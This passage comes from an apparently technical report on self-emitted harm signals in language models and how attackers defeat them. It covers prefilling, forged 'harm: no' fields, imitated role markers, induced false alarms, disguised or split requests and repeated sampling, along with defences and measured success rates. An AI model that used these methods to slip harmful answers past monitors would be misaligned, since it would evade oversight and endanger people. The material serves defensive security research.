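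Models also differ in whether they use an option to withhold an answer when harm is not at issue. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked 13 models to describe the public reaction to posts whose replies they could not see. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when answering in ordinary prose, but in all 40 trials when a template required it to fill in a field for the public mood. It stopped when the template also allowed the value "insufficient evidence", but the nine open models still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials.

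A system instruction may not override the template either. Usman told models not to guess the public mood, which greatly reduced invented opinions in prose but made no difference for four of six models when the template required an answer. The test had only ten trials per model, and inventing opinions is a different problem from giving harmful help. Even so, a developer can't assume that a system message asking for honest harm verdicts will work when the format leaves no place for them.

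Some models broke the format rather than invent an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in prose to all 40 requests for the template, and on a related task Claude Opus 4.8 returned a small data record of its own design that marked the data as insufficient. A program that expects a fixed format would treat such replies as errors. It should withhold them from the user until it has checked them, since the broken format may be the only sign of an objection.

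The provider can also reserve a slot for the signal outside the format that the user controls, such as a separate part of the response. OpenAI's "refusal" field works this way, but a reserved slot is useful only if something fills it. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a user reported that the field stayed empty and the model returned 0 when the template allowed only a whole number. This is a single anecdote about an old version of the software, but it illustrates why the reader should query the signal directly instead of relying on the model to emit it unprompted.

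A provider that uses the probability of a flag token also has to read that probability before any software enforces a template. Such software rules out every token the template forbids, which would normally include the flag.

### Signals at the start or end of an answer

A signal at the start of an answer works only if the model writes the first token. Prefilling lets the user write the opening, so the model starts after the point where the signal should have appeared. In the refusal-token scheme from the previous section, the model would never choose between "refuse" and "respond".

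Ordinary refusals have the same weakness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that prefilling works because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Research cited in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that refusals typically begin within the first 20 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut several models' refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests from nearly 100% to below 10%.

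Training can move the protection further into the answer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a training method designed for other attacks reduced the average success rate of prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% on three models, but the higher average means that others remained vulnerable. The prefilled openings in this test were at most 25 tokens long. In the experiments on *Any-Depth Alignment*, a version of Gemma trained to refuse in the middle of an answer still failed to refuse about half the time after a 500-token opening.

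Checks at fixed intervals held up better because they do not depend on where the answer began. With the same 500-token openings, the unmodified Gemma refused at most 1.3% of the time. Adding the tokens that open the model's turn raised the refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, depending on the set of requests, and the probe caught at least 99.7%. The red flag token, which can appear late in an answer, also stopped nearly all prefilling attacks.

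The written refusals worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model, but the probe still caught nearly everything. A model may therefore have the information needed to recognize a harmful answer even when it doesn't write a refusal.

The reader can also restore a first-position signal by checking the user's request before adding the user's opening to the answer. The request comes before the answer, so nothing in the answer can alter the model's activations on the request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of small open models, recommends placing a safety classifier on the prompt side for this reason.

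A check of the request alone may come too early to detect harm. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations just after the request did not clearly separate harmful conversations from harmless ones, and that the difference became clearer as the answer grew. A disguised request may look innocent until the model starts to answer it. Checking both the request and the answer allows each check to catch attacks that the other misses.

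The reader should check any part of the answer that the user supplied along with the model's own words. Suppose a user writes most of a dangerous procedure as the opening of the answer and the model adds only the final step. That step might look harmless on its own, so a reader that checks only the model's words could pass it.

Anthropic refuses prefilled answers on some of its models, which stops users from writing the start of the answer themselves. But a user can still ask the model to begin its answer in a certain way, which brings back the problem of competing instructions.

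If the signal comes at the end, an answer that hits a length limit, which many services let the user set, may stop before reaching it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a finish reason, a value in the response that shows whether the answer ended normally or was cut off. With it, whoever reads the signal can tell a cut-off answer from a complete one in which the model left out the field.

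The safest rule for a missing verdict is to fail closed, which means withholding the answer unless the reader has received a valid "no". *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly recommends that software agents that take customers' orders stop when a check produces an error and ask for clarification instead of repairing the order automatically. In a chatbot, however, failing closed would block every long but harmless answer that reached the limit.

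The reader can avoid those false alarms by adding "harm:" to the cut-off text and reading the verdict directly. A service that displays text as the model writes it also needs to do this at fixed points, and to hold back the text written since the last check. With checks every 100 tokens, the user would see each part of the answer up to 100 tokens late. If the user asks the model to continue after a cut-off, the next check should cover both parts, because the second half of a dangerous procedure may look harmless on its own.

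## Forging the signal

In the 1960s, callers could make free calls from an AT&T pay phone by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into it. The network sent its control tones along the same path as voices, so its switches could not distinguish the company's tones from a caller's. AT&T changed the tones and tried to keep them secret, but the problem lasted until the 1980s, when a new standard moved control commands to a separate channel.

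*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, uses this history to explain why language models are hard to secure. Schneier argues that developers can block individual attacks once they know about them, but not the whole class, because a model receives commands and data together. Developers cannot separate the two as the phone engineers did, because the text a model receives is supposed to change its behaviour.

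Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection. The solution was to send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the data could never become part of the command (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024, *StruQ*).

The model receives the user's words in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions, and it often writes its harm verdict in the same text as its answer. The developer can completely fix the mixing of verdict and answer, because ordinary software reads the verdict. The mixing of user text and instructions is harder to fix because it involves how the model interprets text.

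### Copied text that looks like a verdict

In the running example, the reader looks for "harm: yes" or "harm: no". Suppose a user requests a dangerous procedure and also asks the model to repeat a sentence containing "harm: no". The model does both and then adds its own verdict, "harm: yes". That verdict is correct, but the text now contains two fields, and the reader has to choose between them.

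The following table shows the result under four rules, assuming that the reader blocks any answer in which it doesn't find a valid "no".

| Reader's rule | Copied "no" before the model's "yes" | Copied "no" after the model's "yes" | Copied "no" in mid-answer, no verdict from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the first match | Passes | Blocks | Passes |
| Use the last match | Blocks | Passes | Passes |
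| Use only the last line | Blocks | Passes if the copy is the last line | Blocks |
| Require exactly one field, on the last line | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

The strictest rule still fails if the user gets the model to end with the copied "no" and leave out its own verdict. A reader that sees only the text cannot distinguish this output from an answer the model itself rated harmless. The strict rule also blocks harmless answers that quote the field, for example when a programmer asks for help writing a reader.

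Putting the field at the start of the answer prevents later copies from replacing it. But a user who can prefill the answer can forge the field, unless the reader tracks which tokens came from the user.

A better solution is to put the answer and the verdict in separate fields of a data record. The reader then finds the verdict by parsing the record's structure instead of searching the text for a phrase, so a "harm: no" copied into the answer remains part of the answer. This gives the verdict its own channel, much as the new standard did for the phone network's commands.

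The reader can also add "harm:" to a copy of the answer and take the next token as the verdict, as described in the previous section. This leaves no doubt about which token is the verdict, but the copied phrase is still in the model's context and could make another "no" more likely. With logits of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", raising the logit of "no" by 2 would make the two equally likely. Pushing the probability of "yes" below a 5% threshold would take an increase of about 4.9, so a reader that uses the probability is harder to fool than one that uses the word.

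### Imitating special tokens and role markers

Before the model runs, software called a tokenizer converts text into tokens. If a user types the written form of a special token, the tokenizer can convert it into that token or into several ordinary ones, depending on its settings. If it produces the special token, the model receives the same token the provider would have inserted. The user could then make part of his message look like a new message from the developer, with different instructions about the harm field.

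A user who could insert a flag token might also make later flags less likely. The red flag token's continuation term trains the model to write after a flag as the reference model would, and the reference model almost never produces the token. This effect is an inference from the formula rather than an experimental result, but it is a good reason to keep flag tokens out of the user's text.

Text that only resembles a marker can also work. Chen, Piet and colleagues planted text in a document for an application to process. The text imitated a finished answer and then gave a new instruction. An undefended Llama model followed that instruction 96% of the time when the text used the application's exact markers, and between 61% and 92% of the time when the markers were altered, depending on the alteration.

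*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from a text's style than from the role markers around it, a weakness that reserved tokens do not fix.

### Raising false alarms on purpose

An attacker may also want harmless text to trigger the signal. Someone who doesn't want assistants to summarize a document could add a passage to it that makes the provider block the summary. A rival could disrupt a company's service by getting its customers' requests blocked. An attacker who plans to misuse a system could first flood its reviewers with false alarms, so that they have less time to review the real misuse or the provider makes the signal less sensitive.

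Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied how an attacker could get another person's requests blocked. In their main scenario, the victim's software adds a template to each request, and the attacker inserts a short text into that template. The attacker might exploit a flaw in the software or persuade the victim to use a template the attacker has prepared. An automated search finds text that makes the safeguard reject harmless requests, such as mathematics and programming questions.

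Some of the safeguards were versions of Llama Guard, a separate classifier from Meta. The search used the weights of Llama Guard 3 to find texts that made it block about 99% of harmless requests when added to the end of them. Banning a list of toxic words from the added text only reduced this to 97.6%, so the provider could not rely on a word list to detect such text.

Without access to the weights, the rate was 85.1% for Llama Guard 3. The researchers also attacked chat models directly and counted their refusals, which are closer to a signal that the answering model emits. The attack made GPT-3.5 refuse 52.7% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refuse 15.5%. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resisted better because it reasons step by step. This explanation is doubtful because OpenAI didn't train GPT-4o to reason at length before answering.

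Newer safeguards were sometimes less resistant than older ones. When the attacker's text appeared at a random place in the request, the first Llama Guard blocked 53.5% of harmless requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 83.5%. A developer who tests only whether a safeguard catches harmful text would miss these false alarms.

Two existing defences against jailbreaks, one that makes random changes to the prompt and one that adds protective text, reduced the attack's success but made the safeguard much worse at its ordinary task. It then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and raised false alarms on more than 10% of harmless ones, even without an attack. Zhang, Xiong and Mao advise users who notice many rejected requests to inspect their software and templates, where they can find and remove the inserted text.

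Training can make a model less likely to reject harmless requests that look forbidden. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set from OpenAI that includes such requests. In one type of task, an attacking model rewrites a harmless request to look forbidden, and the model in training fails if it refuses. GPT-5-Mini passed 79% of these tests before training and all of them afterwards. But its score on a test from another source barely changed, from 91% to 90%, so the improvement may be limited to tasks like those in the training set.

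### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms matter even when nobody causes them on purpose, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the signal flags 95% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or about one in 106.

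In general, if b is the share of conversations that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged conversation is harmful is

P(harmful | flag) = d·b / ( d·b + f·(1 − b) )

Better detection would hardly increase the share of flags that are correct. Even with perfect detection, only about one flag in 101 would be correct, while reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to about one in 12.

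| Situation | Flags per million ordinary conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 10,094 | 1 in 106 |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 10,099 | 1 in 101 |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 1,095 | 1 in 12 |
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms, plus 10,000 forged alarms | 20,094 | 1 in 212 |

In the last row, an attacker floods the reviewers by adding 10,000 harmless conversations that all trigger the signal. This increases traffic by only 1% but nearly doubles the number of flags. If the reviewers can read only 1,000 flagged conversations and pick them at random, they would find about nine harmful ones without the attack and about five with it.

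The provider can make flooding harder by limiting how many alarms from one account enter the queue, though the attacker can use several accounts. The provider can also have a second check that uses more compute examine flagged conversations before a person does. This works best if the two checks make different mistakes, because text designed to trigger one check may also trigger a similar one.

A flag also isn't enough evidence to suspend an account. At these rates, a provider that suspended every flagged account would mostly punish innocent people, including victims of forged alarms. Automatically blocking a single answer is easier to justify, since the user can try again, but it would still affect about one harmless conversation in 100.

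### Keeping user text out of the signal

Users don't need to send flag tokens or role markers, so the provider can set the tokenizer to treat any typed version of them as ordinary text. This prevents users from inserting the real tokens, but they can still imitate them in ordinary words or forge a field like "harm: no", which is itself ordinary text.

StruQ uses software in front of the model to mark the instruction, the data and the start of the response with reserved tokens. The software deletes any text in the data that would produce these tokens, and repeats this until no such text is left, because a deletion can join the text on either side into a new marker.

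Chen, Piet and colleagues also tested how much the reserved tokens contributed. When they used ordinary text as markers but kept the cleaning and special training, the strongest imitation of a marker succeeded about 1% of the time, the same as with reserved tokens. Most of the protection in this test therefore seems to have come from the cleaning and training.

Cleaning users' messages works less well when the harm field is made of ordinary words. Deleting every "harm: no" would damage legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about the field. It would also miss requests that get the model to write the phrase without the user typing it. The provider has to handle copies produced this way when it reads the output.

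Checking token IDs avoids this problem, because a reserved flag has a different ID from any ordinary tokens that spell out its name. If the user can't insert the flag itself and the model copies only its name, the copy won't count as the flag. Reading the flag's probability, as Xhonneux and colleagues do, gives the same protection, but neither method prevents an attack from suppressing the flag.

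Many developers rent a model and receive only text, so they can't check token identities. They can instead generate a random code for each conversation, put it in the system message and accept a verdict only if the model includes the code. A user who doesn't know the code can't forge the field by asking the model to repeat a prepared sentence. But the code is in the model's context, so the model might reveal it or use it in the wrong place. Once a user learns the code, it no longer protects the field, as with AT&T's secret tones.

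Models have become fairly good at keeping such secrets. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5-Mini scored 99% on a test of protecting a password in the system message, even before they trained it. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed. Using a new code for each conversation at least limits the damage from a leak.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

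Asking a model to ignore instructions in the data isn't very effective. In the StruQ experiments, an attack that imitated a finished answer succeeded 96% of the time on an undefended model. A warning before the data reduced the rate only to 83%, and repeating the original instruction after the data reduced it to 39%.

StruQ therefore trains the model to follow only the instructions in the part of the input reserved for them. Half of the training examples are ordinary. Most of the others include an extra instruction in the data, sometimes after an imitation of a finished answer, and the correct response ignores that instruction. Chen, Piet and colleagues tested the method on small Llama and Mistral models with 208 tasks, injecting an instruction to print a harmless phrase.

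| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated answer with exact markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ stopped nearly all the attacks written by hand, and none succeeded more than 2% of the time. The automated attacks worked better because they adapted the text to each task. But they needed more than 100 times as much computation, and one of them, GCG, requires access to the model's weights, so they would be harder to carry out against a commercial service.

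A later method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer the right response to the wrong one. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) improved it in *Meta-SecAlign*. For an input x that contains an injected instruction, let y_w be the answer to the trusted instruction and y_l the answer to the injected one. As in the red flag token's loss, p_θ belongs to the model in training and p_ref to an unchanged copy. The loss is

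L = −log σ( β·log[ p_θ(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x) ] − β·log[ p_θ(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x) ] )

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

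The original SecAlign training always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's legitimate request. After this training, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters completed only 15.5% of tasks on AgentDojo, a test of models that use tools. When the researchers put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data instead, the model completed 84.5%, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% without the defence.

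A model trained to ignore the last instruction might also ignore a request for a harm field if that request came last, so developers who use this training should check that the model still produces the field in ordinary conversations.

Both methods are designed for an honest user and untrusted data, so they don't directly address an attack by the user. StruQ also isn't suited to chatbots, because users would have to mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data. Separating instructions from data suits self-judgement better, because in a second call the developer's question about harm is the only instruction and the whole conversation is data. Neither study tested this use.

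The instruction hierarchy, which ranks users below the system message and the developer, does cover dishonest users. Guo and colleagues define it using sets of permitted responses. Let B_(i−1) be the responses allowed by the higher-ranking messages and C_i the responses that satisfy the next message. Then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if this set isn't empty, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise.

Suppose the system message requires the model to end its answer with an honest verdict, and the user tells it to end every answer with "harm: no". If the answer is harmful, the model can't follow both instructions, so it should ignore the user's. But if the user only asks for the phrase "harm: no" somewhere in the answer, the model can include it and still end with "harm: yes". This response obeys both instructions, but a program that takes the first match as the verdict will record the answer as harmless. Training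 the model to put the system message first therefore doesn't remove the need for a well-designed program to read the verdict.

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy. An attacking model without safety training repeatedly revised its messages to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking rule, and a short program checked whether each attempt had worked. Across 16 tests, the rate at which GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking rule rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also got better at resisting fake system messages, which the researchers had used only for testing.

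In a more demanding test, 127 paid workers attacked the models and could revise their attempts. They usually competed for a shared $510 bounty for each combination of model and task type.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a successful attack | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second call to check the answer | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

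The training made attacks much harder but didn't stop them. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the finished defence, the attacker's success rate also rose gradually. The second call slowed the rise. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary use, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

Some of the training tasks resemble filling in a harm field, since they require the model to include a certain word, add a disclaimer or use a fixed data format whatever the user says. A program can easily check whether the field is present, but not whether "yes" or "no" is the right verdict, and Guo and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that needed such a judgement. The training should therefore help more against a missing field than against a wrong verdict. However, the trained model also followed safety rules in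 the system message better, and its unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, so some of the benefit may extend to judgements about harm.

Models still have trouble when instructions from many levels of authority conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on such conflicts, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resolved only 42.7% of them correctly. GPT-5.4 resolved 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by putting the rule about the harm signal in the highest-ranking message available and keeping other instructions about the signal out of the conversation.

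## Getting harmful help without setting off the signal

A user can sometimes get harmful help from a model without suppressing or forging its harm signal. The answer may disguise the harm, or the user may combine several answers that are harmless on their own. The signal may also come after the user has read the answer, or the user may keep trying until the signal misses a harmful answer.

### Disguised content

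A model can write harmful information in a code, or replace the words that would reveal the harm with innocent ones. A harm signal that responds to how dangerous the text looks then won't flag it.

In principle, a signal from the answering model should detect harm in a disguised answer better than a small separate classifier. The model has to process both the real content and the disguise to write the answer, so it has the information to recognize the harm. A smaller classifier may be unable to decode the text.

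But a model that can decode a text doesn't always judge its content. Yang and colleagues tested requests that hid a short harmful phrase in scattered characters for the model to piece together. Four large models gave unsafe answers 91% of the time, compared with about 1.8% for plain requests, so they could evidently work out the phrase. A model that gave a separate verdict on its finished answer might do better, but the study didn't test this.

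The same study ran seven separate classifiers, which caught only 23% to 64% of the unsafe answers to altered requests. The correct labels came mostly from larger general-purpose models, which suggests that larger models understand more disguised text. The evidence is weak because people checked only a sample of those labels. The larger models may also have had trouble, since 10% of the labels were "disputed" when a request demanded an encoded answer, compared with 1.2% in the whole dataset.

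In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) provide a closer test. They trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it was meant to protect. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. The answering model's activations therefore contain much of the information needed to detect harm, and even a very simple classifier like the probe can use it. But the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests, and it worked best combined with a separate classifier, because the two made different mistakes. The experiment didn't test a flag that the model itself emits, so we don't know whether such a flag would use this information equally well.

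The main defence against disguise is to judge the answer together with the request. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer alone. Attackers got past it by disguising answers so that they made sense only alongside the request. The newer system uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing.

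Anthropic paid people to attack both systems. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so the improvement could be partly luck. A model-emitted signal automatically benefits from context because the whole conversation is already in the model's input, but this also exposes the signal to the attacker's words.

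Disguise also worsens the answers an attacker gets. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Because the drop varied so much, they expect attackers to find disguises that reduce the score less.

### Requests divided into harmless parts

When a user splits a dangerous task into innocent questions, even a perfect verdict on each answer is "no". *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a test with 253 harmful tasks, each split into about six parts. Three separate classifiers received the parts one at a time, without the rest of the task, and labelled about 97% of them harmless. If the remaining 3% were spread at random, a six-part task would raise at least one alarm only 17% of the time:

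1 − 0.97^6 ≈ 0.17

The remedy is to judge the conversation as a whole. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared ways of doing this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks. In each, a user made a series of requests to an agent, a model that can use tools such as email. A language model acting as the monitor rated how suspicious the conversation was from 1 to 10, and the researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of the harmless tasks raised an alarm.

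They also checked whether the first alarm came on time, meaning between the agent's first harmful step and its completion of the harmful goal.

| What the monitor received and rated | Harmful tasks flagged | First alarm on time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, rated for its overall purpose | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, rated for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
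| Relevant quotations from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

When the monitor read the whole conversation, it caught most of the tasks it had missed, but its first alarm usually came too early, often on a harmless preparatory step. The 17% partly reflects strict scoring, because many of the early alarms came on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. An early alarm still prevents the harm, but the provider has to interrupt the user on little evidence.

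These results are probably optimistic. Gemma 4 both wrote and monitored the conversations, and the tasks weren't designed to evade a monitor. A false alarm rate of 10% would also be too high for a chat service. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, as in the previous section's example, only about one alarm in 1,050 would be correct.

In the running example, the developer could ask the model to judge its latest answer together with all the earlier ones. "Harm: yes" would then mean that the answers are dangerous in combination. This works only within one conversation, and a user can start a new one for each question.

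*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks spread over separate conversations, using 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. When a weaker model split each question into parts, sent them to GPT-5 and combined the replies, its answers were right about half the time.

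The researchers then tried to distinguish parts of refused questions from parts of similar questions that models normally answer. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.60, and training it on examples of the attack raised its AUC to 0.76.

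Judging users worked better than judging single requests. The software kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and gave them to a model to judge together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, though the trained Llama Guard gained only 0.03. Keeping the most suspicious requests is safer than keeping the latest ones, because an attacker can push harmful requests out of a recent history by asking many harmless questions. Even then, enough harmless questions greatly increased false alarms.

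A provider could use a harm signal to choose which requests to keep. The probability of "yes" in the harm field might be 3% for one answer and 0.01% for another. Both are too low to justify blocking, but the provider could store these probabilities and send the highest-scoring exchanges to a second check.

### Text that reaches the user before the verdict

A service that relies on an end tag has to hold back the whole answer until the tag arrives. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait 20 seconds to see the first word of a 1,000-token answer.

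Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, call a check on the complete answer full detection. In partial detection, a monitor checks the text as it grows and can stop it midway. Classifiers trained on complete answers are poor at this because they learned to judge finished texts. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of harmful answers caught:

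F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is the average of separate scores for harmful and harmless answers. For a classifier based on Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 93% on complete answers to 79% on partial ones.

The Streaming Content Monitor is a separate model trained for partial detection. Its training data consist of 29,000 requests and answers with a label for every word. A language model first marked the harmful sentences, and software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. These labels are crude, since even an ordinary noun counts as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence.

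The monitor learns to score each token and also the complete answer. An extra term in the loss makes the two kinds of score agree:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_answer + c_answer · c_token)

Here c_answer is the estimated probability that the whole answer is harmful, and c_token is the highest score of any token in it. If c_answer is 0.9 and c_token is 0.2, the term is about 1.27. Raising c_token to 0.9 reduces the term to about 0.09. This trains the monitor to score at least one token as harmful in any harmful answer, which helps it react before the answer is complete.

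The monitor stops the answer once it has counted k harmful tokens. Its three versions had F1 scores between 95.6% and 97.9%, about as good as full detection or better. On average, they needed only the first 18% of a harmful answer to detect it, and they stopped over 80% of harmful answers within the first 30%. The provider can adjust k. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%.

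The monitor can check one token while the model writes the next, so it delays the text by only one token. But if it stops a 1,000-token answer 18% of the way through, the user has already seen about 180 tokens, which could include something useful to an attacker. The largest version also stopped about 2% of harmless answers.

The test may also have been easier than real use. Nearly 99% of the harmful answers in the dataset followed harmful requests, compared with 37% of the harmless ones. The monitor also reads the request, which gives it a strong clue before the answer begins. An answer that becomes dangerous near the end, after an innocent-looking request, would be harder to stop early.

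The red flag token is also a form of partial detection, and it needs no second model.

Some providers already hold text back until they have checked it. According to *Content streaming*, apparently a copy of Microsoft's Azure documentation, the default setting releases text in chunks. Customers can choose to show text immediately, but the filter's result may then lag by about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. OpenAI's developer guide, *Safety checks*, says the company may delay answers to a user who seems to be violating its policies while it runs additional checks. If an answer fails, none of it appears. Most users don't have to wait, but this approach depends on OpenAI having already identified the right users.

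### Repeated attempts and what a block reveals

Repeated sampling works even against a very accurate signal. If the signal misses 2% of attempts, 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of at least one miss. Real attempts are not fully independent. If the signal always missed the same 2% of requests and always caught the others, repeating a request would not help the attacker. Attackers therefore vary their requests. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that success against the models of that time rose steadily with the number of varied attempts. The red flag token held up well against 16 tries per request, but an attacker can make many more.

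A visible block also helps the attacker choose the next attempt. It answers a yes-or-no question and so gives at most one bit of information. If the signal misses a share q of attempts, the average amount is

H(q) = −q·log₂(q) − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

When the signal misses only 2% of attempts, each result gives the attacker about 0.14 bits of information, because he can nearly always predict it. Each result gives a full bit if the signal misses half the attempts, so ten results can single out one possibility among 1,024. A provider that returned the harm probability itself would reveal much more, because the attacker could tell whether a small change had helped even when the signal caught both versions.

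The provider can't completely hide a block, because the attacker notices that no answer arrived. It can use the same message for different kinds of failure, so the attacker is less sure of the cause. It can also release the answer, log the flag and act later, but then the attacker has the harmful text. That may be acceptable for minor violations, but not for nerve agent instructions.

Vague messages also hurt honest users, who need to know why a request failed. OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* offers a compromise by telling users that a check may delay or withhold an answer, and that a notice about a check doesn't by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. An earlier version of the page mentions older messages that told users their conversations had "multiple flags", which reveals more about the account. Even the newer notice can help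 an attacker, since it suggests that a request looked suspicious even though the answer eventually came through.

### Limits on accounts

An attacker facing a 2% miss rate should expect 49 blocked attempts before the first success. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87%. If the provider suspends an account after five flags, that chance falls to about 10%, but an attacker with 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts and keep the 87% chance.

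Such a limit would also catch innocent people. If a user has 100 harmless conversations a month, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of five or more flags that month is about 0.3%. Among a million such users, the provider would suspend about 3,400. People who study diseases or computer security would be at much greater risk because their work would trigger the signal repeatedly. A provider can reduce this harm by having a person review the conversations before suspending an account.

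OpenAI applies limits to organisations as well as individual users. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI also acts when suspicious cybersecurity activity in an organisation's traffic exceeds set thresholds. Researchers in the life sciences can apply for a less restricted version of its services.

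Developers can also send OpenAI a stable identifier for each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them, and it asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so it can't undo a mistaken block. The identifiers don't help when someone divides a task between competing companies, since each company has a record of only its own part.

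## How attacking a separate classifier differs

An attacker facing a separate classifier needs a prompt that makes the answering model give a harmful answer and makes the classifier miss it. When the answering model emits the harm signal itself, a single weakness in that model may let the attacker both get the harmful answer and keep the signal from flagging it.

### What the signal shares with the answer

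The model produces its harm signal and its answer with the same weights, so text that an attacker optimises on those weights can affect both. Both also depend on the same context, which includes everything the user typed. Because the model has learned to follow instructions, the user can try to give it instructions about the signal. The signal also usually appears in the same text as the answer, where the user can try to forge it.

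A separate check doesn't have to share any of these, though in practice it often shares some.

| Check | Same weights as the answer | Receives the user's prompt | Trained to follow instructions | Verdict in the same text as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal emitted with the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Self-judgement of request and answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-judgement of the answer alone | Yes | No | Yes | No |
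| Different chat model as judge | No | Optional | Yes | No |
| Separate classifier with fixed labels | No | Optional | Sometimes | No |

A user can still affect a check that receives only the answer by influencing what the answer contains. Some classifiers may also have kept a tendency to follow instructions. Llama Guard 2, for example, is Meta's general-purpose model Llama 3, trained further to label unsafe text.

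### The chance of undetected harm

An attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer and the check misses it:

P(undetected harm) = P(harmful answer) × P(missed | harmful answer)

The second factor is the miss rate among the harmful answers that the attack produces. It can be much higher than the miss rate a developer measures on a general set of harmful requests, because whatever makes the model answer may also make the check fail.

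Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model, and a check labels each request. In 200 of them, the attacker uses a trick that affects both the model and the check. The model answers 90% of these, and the check misses half. The model answers 5% of the other 800, and the check misses 2%.

| | Requests | Harmful answers | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trick | 200 | 180 | 90 |
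| Without the trick | 800 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 90.8 |

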